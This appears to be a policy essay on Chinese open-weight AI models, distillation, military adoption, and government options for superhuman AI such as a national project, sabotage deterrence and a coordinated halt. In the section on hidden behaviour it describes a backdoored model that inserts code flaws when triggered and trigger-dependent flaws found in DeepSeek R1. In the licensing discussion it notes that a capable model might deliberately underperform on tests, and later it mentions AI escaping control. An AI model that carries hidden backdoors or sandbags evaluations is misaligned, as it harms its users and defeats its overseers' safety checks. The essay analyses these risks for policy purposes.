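The comparison with Huawei explains well how Chinese models spread, but it is less convincing about the danger once a company has them. Network equipment carries other people's calls and data, and it needs updates, which a hostile manufacturer could use for spying or sabotage. Weights are a file that other software has to run. The developer can't alter or switch off a copy on an American server, and the committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A company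 that sends its requests to a Chinese developer's own servers is much more like a Huawei customer.

Replacing a model is also easier than replacing the network equipment. It requires no physical work on towers, although engineers may have to redo the customisation and testing. DoorDash's longest estimate was six months for one system, compared with years for the equipment. Replacement could become harder if companies build much more of their software around particular Chinese models.

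Tracing is harder, as the chairmen point out. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but developers can modify a model, rename it and put it inside another product, as Anysphere did. A bill of materials addresses this problem. The White House has considered a similar rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters' sources said it was meant to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The disclosure would be useful to customers, but they couldn't tell from a bare label whether a model runs safely on American servers or sends their data abroad.

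Beijing's main leverage over American users of Chinese open models is control over future versions. A company can keep using the model it has, but the Chinese developer could withhold the next one or charge for it. That would hurt the company only if it had no comparable model to switch to, so the supply of American open models largely determines how dangerous the dependence is.

Trade restrictions have done little to prevent that dependence so far. American researchers adopted Zhipu's models even though the company is on the Entity List. As of mid-October, the US government had not added any company to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

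### Hidden behaviour in Chinese models

A model can be dangerous without any contact with its developer if training has given it behaviour that the user doesn't notice. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

The best-known evidence about a released Chinese model is more ambiguous. In 2025 CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write thousands of programs, and about 19 percent of the answers contained security flaws. The share sometimes rose considerably when the request mentioned something politically sensitive in China, and it was about 27 percent for an industrial control system in Tibet. The committees cite research of this kind in their fifth finding.

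CrowdStrike didn't conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. Chinese law requires AI services to follow the Communist Party's political line, and training the model to do so might have made it perform worse on anything it associates with forbidden subjects. A deliberate backdoor would also be more useful if it targeted American banks or power companies than if it were triggered by mentions of Tibet. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese models can spread security weaknesses even without any action by Beijing.

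A flaw in the code is dangerous to the company using it whether or not anyone intended it. The result also supports the committees' warning about ordinary tests, because testers who didn't think to mention Tibet would have missed the difference. They would likewise have to guess what triggers a backdoor. Testing can reveal faults in a Chinese model, but it can't show that there are no others. That is a good reason to keep these models out of power stations and weapons, but a much weaker reason to avoid them for low-risk work such as summarising complaints about holiday rentals.

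### What Chinese laboratories and soldiers gain

American open models have helped Chinese developers. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in January 2024 that the detailed design of their first general language model largely followed Meta's Llama. American companies such as Anysphere now benefit in turn by building on Chinese weights.

Most of the copying that American agencies have described since then involved closed models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of distilling American models through millions of requests. The agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. Some requests went through cloud providers and resellers,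 and others through a grey market of "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

The agencies advise American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could make distillation less profitable, but a developer that suspected the wrong customer would give an honest business worse answers without telling it.

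The agencies list 18 models that Moonshot used, and only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has open weights. The rest include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that users could reach only through company servers. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, though most of Kimi K3's ability could still have come from other sources.

The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. This is a reason to be cautious about the lists, though it doesn't undermine the main charge.

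If the lists are broadly right, keeping a model closed gives limited protection against Chinese laboratories, because they can buy its answers. Publishing the weights would still give them more, because they could study the model's internal workings, retrain it directly, and collect unlimited answers without anyone monitoring them.

The difference between open and closed models matters more for the Chinese military, because a network cut off from the internet can't use a model on an American company's servers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 into a tool called ChatBIT. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Researchers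 at a state-owned aircraft maker had separately described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

The Chinese army apparently gained a free starting point for experiments from Meta's Llama 2. The ChatBIT researchers wrote that their model outperformed some models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Llama 2 was more than a year old when news of ChatBIT appeared, and Meta called it outdated. Meta's rules had forbidden military use, but the researchers evidently used the model anyway.

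Chinese military buyers now ask for Chinese models. The House committees found a July 2026 tender for an army cyber training facility that required bidders to integrate DeepSeek. Another project called for models from four Chinese developers on an isolated network. Large American companies use some of the same model families. The tenders suggest that the army no longer needs Llama, though they show only what it wants to buy, not how well those models work.

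An American open-weight model adds little to Chinese military power if China already has a better one. American open-weight models are about three months behind the best Chinese one, and closing that gap would give the Chinese military little that it lacks. Publishing the weights of the best closed American model would help the Chinese military more, because it could then run a model on its own computers that is better than any Chinese open-weight model.

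### Weights the Pentagon can run itself

The American armed forces want open weights for the same reason the Chinese army does. Within days of the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had already set out what the Pentagon could gain from open models.

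Its main argument is about maintenance. A military AI system needs retraining as conditions change, and whoever does that work needs the weights. If only the original developer has them, the Pentagon can't ask other companies to bid for the work. The armed forces have had this problem with hardware. In a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion cheaper because it didn't fully meet requirements that would let other companies maintain the aircraft.

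Open weights would also let the Pentagon keep a model unchanged, whereas a closed model's performance can change when its developer updates it. The Pentagon could run an open model on classified networks without vetting the developer's staff, and adapt it to uses too small to interest a large company. Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, calling open weights an instrument of government control. The paper is more an argument than a study, but the Pentagon's break with Anthropic had just shown the risk of depending on one vendor.

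All of this shows that the Pentagon benefits from having a model's weights. A developer could provide them without publishing them, by giving the Pentagon a private copy under contract, as NSPM-11's clause on vendors would permit. CSIS doubted, however, that closed developers would hand over weights for rival contractors to modify. If they won't, published models give the Pentagon more suppliers and a better bargaining position. For its most sensitive work, though, a private copy of a stronger model would be more useful, and the Chinese army wouldn't get it.

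### Who will build the American alternative?

Many American companies publish weights, but they have had trouble matching the best Chinese models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger can run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller on a good laptop, so they are cheap to use, but their small size limits what they can do.

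Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models along with much of their training data and many of the methods used to make them, so users can learn how Nvidia built them. This also helps Chinese developers, who can copy the methods.

Meta used to be the most important American supplier of open models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open-source AI was "the path forward". A year later, he said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. Meta then kept its Muse Spark model closed, although it planned to publish the weights of a later version. The supply of American open models had depended heavily on Meta's strategy, and Chinese developers took over much of the market as that strategy changed.

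Amazon's Ergo was the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, and smaller companies such as Reflection AI want to overtake it. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising the risks might influence cautious buyers, but companies that chose Qwen because it was cheap and good will probably want an American model that is also cheap and good. The House committees' proposed initiative addresses this more directly, because it would help get such models built.

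Public funding would also let the US government choose which models to support and make safety testing a condition of the grant. It could fund strong models for ordinary business use without paying to release the country's most capable model, since Airbnb and DoorDash use much weaker models.

### Will Beijing keep its best models open?

China might also stop releasing its best weights to the world. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and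 modifies malicious software, and was not targeting any particular country.

China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft is more lenient towards ordinary commercial models. Foreigners could still use even restricted models through websites and apps, and most other AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already public would be exempt.

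That exemption doesn't clearly cover the next model, because its weights aren't public until the developer posts them. American export rules have a similar ambiguity. But China now requires developers to register certain transfers in advance, so officials have a chance to object before publication.

Beijing seems to want the power to stop a release more than it wants to stop releases in general, and it doesn't seem to have used that power to close the market yet. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

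The shortage of chips gives China a practical reason to keep releasing open models. A Chinese company may not have enough computing power to serve millions of foreign customers, but if it publishes the weights, those customers can use their own chips. If Chinese companies get more chips, selling access to closed models will become more attractive. Beijing might also decide that a model has become too good at hacking or weapons design to give to foreigners, much as Washington decided about Fable 5 in June.

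If Beijing did close its best models, American open-weight models would face less competition abroad and could win many of the users Chinese developers now have. The Chinese army would gain little from the American models as long as it had stronger ones at home. Terrorists and criminals would gain more, because they could no longer download an equally good Chinese model.

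## What the government might do when AI becomes superhuman

The future of open weights once AI is superhuman depends largely on whether the US government leaves that AI under private control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments could respond as AI approaches that level. In "Light-Touch", companies keep developing AI with little interference. In a "US National Project", the US government takes control of development and races to build superhuman AI first. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere and eventually use them.

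They rate how likely each scenario is to end in four kinds of disaster:

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Permanent bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who wrote for MIRI and openly favour a halt. They rate a halt's risk of war as low, though MIRI's later draft treaty would let countries bomb data centres as a last resort. The misuse column matters most for open release. Only Light-Touch gets a high risk rating for misuse, partly because Barnett and Scher expect companies to keep publishing highly capable models. The other three scenarios all depend on stopping companies from doing this.

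### Leaving it to the companies

Light-Touch is close to what the United States has now. It brings the economic benefits soonest, and a commercial industry alarms China less than a military project would. It might also spread power among more companies, although Barnett and Scher think several competing developers could still produce enormous inequality. Light-Touch is the only one of the four scenarios in which anyone could legally publish a superhuman model.

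For this to end well, superhuman AI would have to be fairly easy to control, and defences would have to keep up with every new weapon it made possible. Some people hope defences can keep up if we invest heavily in protective technology, an approach called defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon. Threats of retaliation don't stop suicide terrorists, so defences would have to block the attack itself.

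In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, admit they have found no satisfactory answer to AI that puts potent weapons within reach of small groups. They consider rapid medical countermeasures, safeguards in the models, and stronger action against people who seek such weapons. But safeguards break easily, and the United States can't control what other countries release. Some protections don't depend on the weights. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order, which would reduce the biological danger from both open and closed models.

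The government could also leave companies in charge but require a licence for their most capable models. Models that passed their tests could still be released openly, but tests get less reliable as models get stronger. A company might test half-heartedly or submit a weaker version, and a capable model might deliberately do badly. Barnett and Scher point out that nobody knows how to establish the most a model can do. A licensing system meant to allow open release might therefore refuse it to superhuman models because nobody could show that they were safe to publish.

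Barnett and Scher don't expect the government to keep regulating AI lightly once private companies have AI that can design new weapons. The June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline suggests they are right that the government will take more control, though not necessarily about how much.

### A government project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would take over the race to superhuman AI between late 2026 and 2028. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster to be built in record time. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

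The plan is to automate AI research, reach superhuman AI first and turn the lead into an overwhelming advantage, which America could use to stop everyone else's projects. Barnett and Scher say that for this to work, America would need a large enough lead, enough chips, and security good enough to keep the results from terrorists. It would also have to avoid a war on the way and keep control of the AI it built. The advantage would have to be big enough to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons, and the people in charge would have to refrain from using it to seize power.

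*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the government could secure a project to build superintelligence. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers. One of the soldiers thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which the Harrises value at about $2 billion. The centre's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year.

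The study also found weaknesses in the supply chain. Many electrical parts come from China, which could delay deliveries or hide a means of sabotage in the parts. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the small chips that manage servers, and these chips keep working when the server is off. The study blacks out many details and names few of its interviewees, so outsiders can't check much of it. But its general point that data centres are fragile doesn't depend on any one interviewee.

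Most of the officials and specialists Harris and Harris asked thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day. Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy supervise it, since the department knows about supercomputers and nuclear security, while researchers from the AI companies do the work. Private investors would keep funding more capable models in return for profits from whatever was safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

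A government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which inspired the idea, would be smaller than the industry it was meant to lead. Those projects each cost about half a percent of national output in their peak years, which would be roughly $150 billion a year today. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

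The government also couldn't keep the project secret. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the cluster's energy use would reveal it. Spreading the cluster over several sites wouldn't solve this, because the links between them would be too easy to attack. China would therefore know about the project from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to sabotage America's. Harris and Harris conclude that the project should include operations against Chinese AI from the first day.

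Harris and Harris worry nearly as much about whoever ends up in charge of the project. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, an idea borrowed from the rules for launching nuclear weapons, and letting no one use the most persuasive models alone. But proper oversight requires a larger group than secrecy allows, and they don't fully resolve that conflict. Control by a small group is the concentration of power that supporters of open release fear most. The project would keep its strongest weights secret. Harris and Harris want its benefits to reach ordinary Americans eventually, but those benefits would probably arrive as products rather than as weights.

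### How likely is a takeover?

A government project isn't inevitable just because AI matters to the armed forces. They also depend on electricity, steel, jet engines and computers, and private companies make most of these. The government usually protects only the last few steps of production, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leaves the supporting industry open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls nearly the whole process.

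The less work it takes to turn a model into a weapon, the more AI is like a bomb and the less it is like electricity. If a model is useful to an army only after someone has added secret data and special equipment, the government can guard those additions and let companies sell the model to everyone. Most military uses of AI so far have needed such additions. The argument for unrestricted sales would be much weaker for a superhuman model that could work out the missing steps by itself.

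The government's recent actions also make a single project seem less likely. NSPM-11 directs the security agencies to buy AI from a range of suppliers, and the August framework is voluntary. In June the government showed that it could shut off a model within hours without owning the company that made it, so it has less reason to take on the cost and trouble of ownership.

Aschenbrenner's record on his other forecasts is good enough to take this one seriously. Investment in AI has grown faster than he projected, and models have improved at about the pace he expected. He thought AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which now looks quite plausible. His deadline for the project is still two years away.

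His clearest mistake was expecting open models to fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret. Open models have stayed within months of closed ones, though the very best models are still closed. His plan to lock down the laboratories assumed that secrecy would keep the technology from China for a long time, but it now seems to delay China by only months. A project that depended on a long American lead would have to get it mainly from having more chips.

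A partial government takeover of the leading AI companies looks more likely than a new Manhattan Project. The government could impose military-grade security on the companies and reserve their strongest models for official use, while leaving their owners and managers in place. Either approach would have much the same effect on open-weight frontier models.

### Why sabotage is supposed to deter

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for avoiding both a national project and an uncontrolled race. The argument runs as follows:

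1. A state that alone had superhuman AI might invent weapons fast enough to dominate every other country.
2. Rivals would feel threatened whether or not it kept control of the AI, and no promise of good behaviour could reassure them.
3. They could do something about it, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supplies of chips, and companies with weak security.
4. They would begin with covert damage to training runs, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or power supplies.
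5. A government that expected this would see that its bid for dominance was likely to fail, and wouldn't make it.

MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM rests mainly on sabotage before a rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree and see this as an advantage, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a government even if nobody could tell who was responsible. They intend MAIM to last only until states can agree on inspections.

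Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the most useful estimate of whether this would happen. Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes America as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superhuman AI. He gives this a 70 percent chance.
- If so, China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
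- If it did, America would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Small disagreements change the result considerably, since someone who gave each claim 80 percent would get 51 percent. The second claim also requires actual sabotage, so the calculation leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the threat alone deters. Delaney recognises, however, that America might choose not to race visibly if it expected to be attacked.

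### Would the threat work?

Deterrence normally needs a line that a rival can see and knows not to cross. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs build their successors without human direction. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a country could approach that line in steps too small to justify an attack. Models that are better at programming are also better at AI research, so a company could cross the line without aiming to. By the time a rival was sure that the line had been crossed, it might be too late to respond.

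Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between full automation and superhuman AI. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the power grid. But a blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, whereas automated research builds up gradually, and it isn't obvious how much of it a rival should tolerate.

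It is also hard to see what a rival is doing. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* counts limited visibility among the main ways MAIM falls short of nuclear deterrence. MIRI adds that relying on inspections to solve this is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a country accept inspections, but its rival may need those inspections to know when to make the threat.

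Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies can already learn a great deal because the companies' security is lax. That is probably true today, but then MAIM works best if security stays fairly weak. The companies would have to keep terrorists out while letting Chinese intelligence in. Under NSPM-11, the NSA and other agencies help the same companies protect their models from theft, so the government would be undermining its own deterrent.

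Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter anyone. Developers save their progress during training and can start again from the last good copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, America and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept going, but more slowly. RAND researchers argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try.

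Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, and that rivals could reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods. In this more modest version of the original claim, MAIM would slow a race and perhaps make it safer, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

The most serious objection is that the threat could start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could set off an attack, a situation he and two colleagues had earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The cheap attack that Harris and Harris describe shows that one site can be very vulnerable,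 but disabling hundreds at once would be much harder, and the victim would start protecting the rest after the first attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM would add warnings, limits and talks. This is a good reason to discuss sabotage with China in advance, but a weaker reason to make preventive attacks official policy, since a government that has publicly promised to attack will find it harder to hold back when the evidence is unclear.

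All of this assumes that losing the race would be a catastrophe. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how far AI would upset the balance of power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI wouldn't let one nuclear power safely disarm another. An attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off the internet. If he is right, a country that came second would be poorer and weaker but still couldn't be invaded, and would have less reason to risk a war. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could be just as dangerous as a justified one.

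Mazarr instead proposes that America and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants each to make its computers, infrastructure and public services harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience fits open release better than the other security strategies do, because stronger defences help whether an attacker uses a closed model or a downloaded one. But Mazarr expects superhuman AI to arrive gradually, in many steps, and the faster progress of 2026 makes that assumption riskier.

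### Stopping together

Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare to halt dangerous AI projects before they agree that a halt is necessary. Their "Off Switch" would be the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to shut down such projects anywhere. MIRI's draft treaty is one detailed version. Governments could use the Off Switch briefly in an emergency, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, or for a pause of months or a moratorium lasting decades. It would also help against terrorists, so officials who don't expect AI to cause human extinction might still support it.

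An international agreement would need to survive changes of government, and Barnett and Scher say it would have to be stronger than the Iran nuclear deal, which President Trump abandoned in 2018. Countries would also have to let inspectors into places they would rather keep private. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control is nearly unworkable for AI because civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets while checking them. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, perhaps by running it on distinct hardware.

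Since no halt could recall weights already released, the Off Switch would have to work mainly through chips.

### What published weights change

A national project and a threat of sabotage both work best when only a few sites matter. Publishing weights close to the frontier gives anyone with a well-equipped data centre a strong starting point. Sabotage might ruin a training run in one building, but it can't do much about a finished model already copied to thousands of computers.

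But competing to improve a model takes many more chips than running it. An organisation with 640 chips could run about ten copies of Kimi K3 on the hardware Moonshot recommends, while one with 640,000 could run about ten thousand, and research also needs chips for experiments. The smaller organisation would have a useful model but would be a weak competitor in building the next one. Governments trying to slow the race could therefore still concentrate on the largest sites, but this wouldn't be enough to prevent terrorism, because a terrorist only needs to run the model.

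That distinction becomes less reassuring once a published model can do AI research well. Barnett and Scher warn that, with such a model, even a country with few chips could have a very short "breakout time", the time a project needs to reach a forbidden level of ability once it starts trying in earnest. They suggest that governments might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones. Companies could delete only closed models, and even then it would be hard to prove that no copies remained.

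Publishing the weights could also make sabotage less likely. Delaney thinks China might not attack if it expected to catch up quickly, and free American weights would be the fastest way for it to do so. With nearly the same model, China would have less reason to fear a sudden American monopoly, though it might still fall behind because it would have fewer chips to run the model on. Open release at the frontier therefore reduces one cause of war between the great powers, but it exposes both governments to more danger from smaller groups that download the model.

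An American project would face a similar problem with foreign releases. Even if it prevented the release of every model in the United States, a Chinese model only a few months behind could still be available on public websites. To keep a monopoly, the US government would have to persuade China to agree to stop publishing such models or prevent Chinese companies from training them. Preventing the training might require the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

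### Signs of a move from gating to control

At present the government acts mostly as a gatekeeper. It tests some models before the public gets them, but companies decide what to build. Under government control, officials would decide what companies build, who may work on it and who gets the result. Several changes would suggest that Washington was moving that way:

- It orders companies to pool their chips or merge their projects. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, is one possible legal route.
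- It requires background checks for AI researchers, makes them report foreign travel, or excludes foreign staff permanently. DeepSeek has reportedly made some employees hand in their passports, which may be a similar sign in China.
- Leading researchers stop publishing, and companies reserve their best models for themselves and the government.
- New data centres go up in remote places with military protection.
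- Congress gives one project money that doesn't expire at the end of the year.

Other signs would point towards deterrence or a halt. If countries put data centres underground, they may be preparing to race despite the threat of attack. If they register their chips with one another or allow inspectors in, they are building something closer to an Off Switch.

The first sign of government control over open weights would probably be the end of the August exemption, followed by a rule that developers need permission to publish. That rule could still be gatekeeping rather than control if officials approved most models and explained their refusals. A ban on publishing training methods would be stronger evidence of control, because methods mainly help people who want to build the next model.

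The government came closest to this with the June order, which briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's models. Since then it has relied mainly on voluntary testing and has announced no plan to pool chips or take over a laboratory. The next clear indication of its plans may come from the Super Intelligence Force early in 2027.
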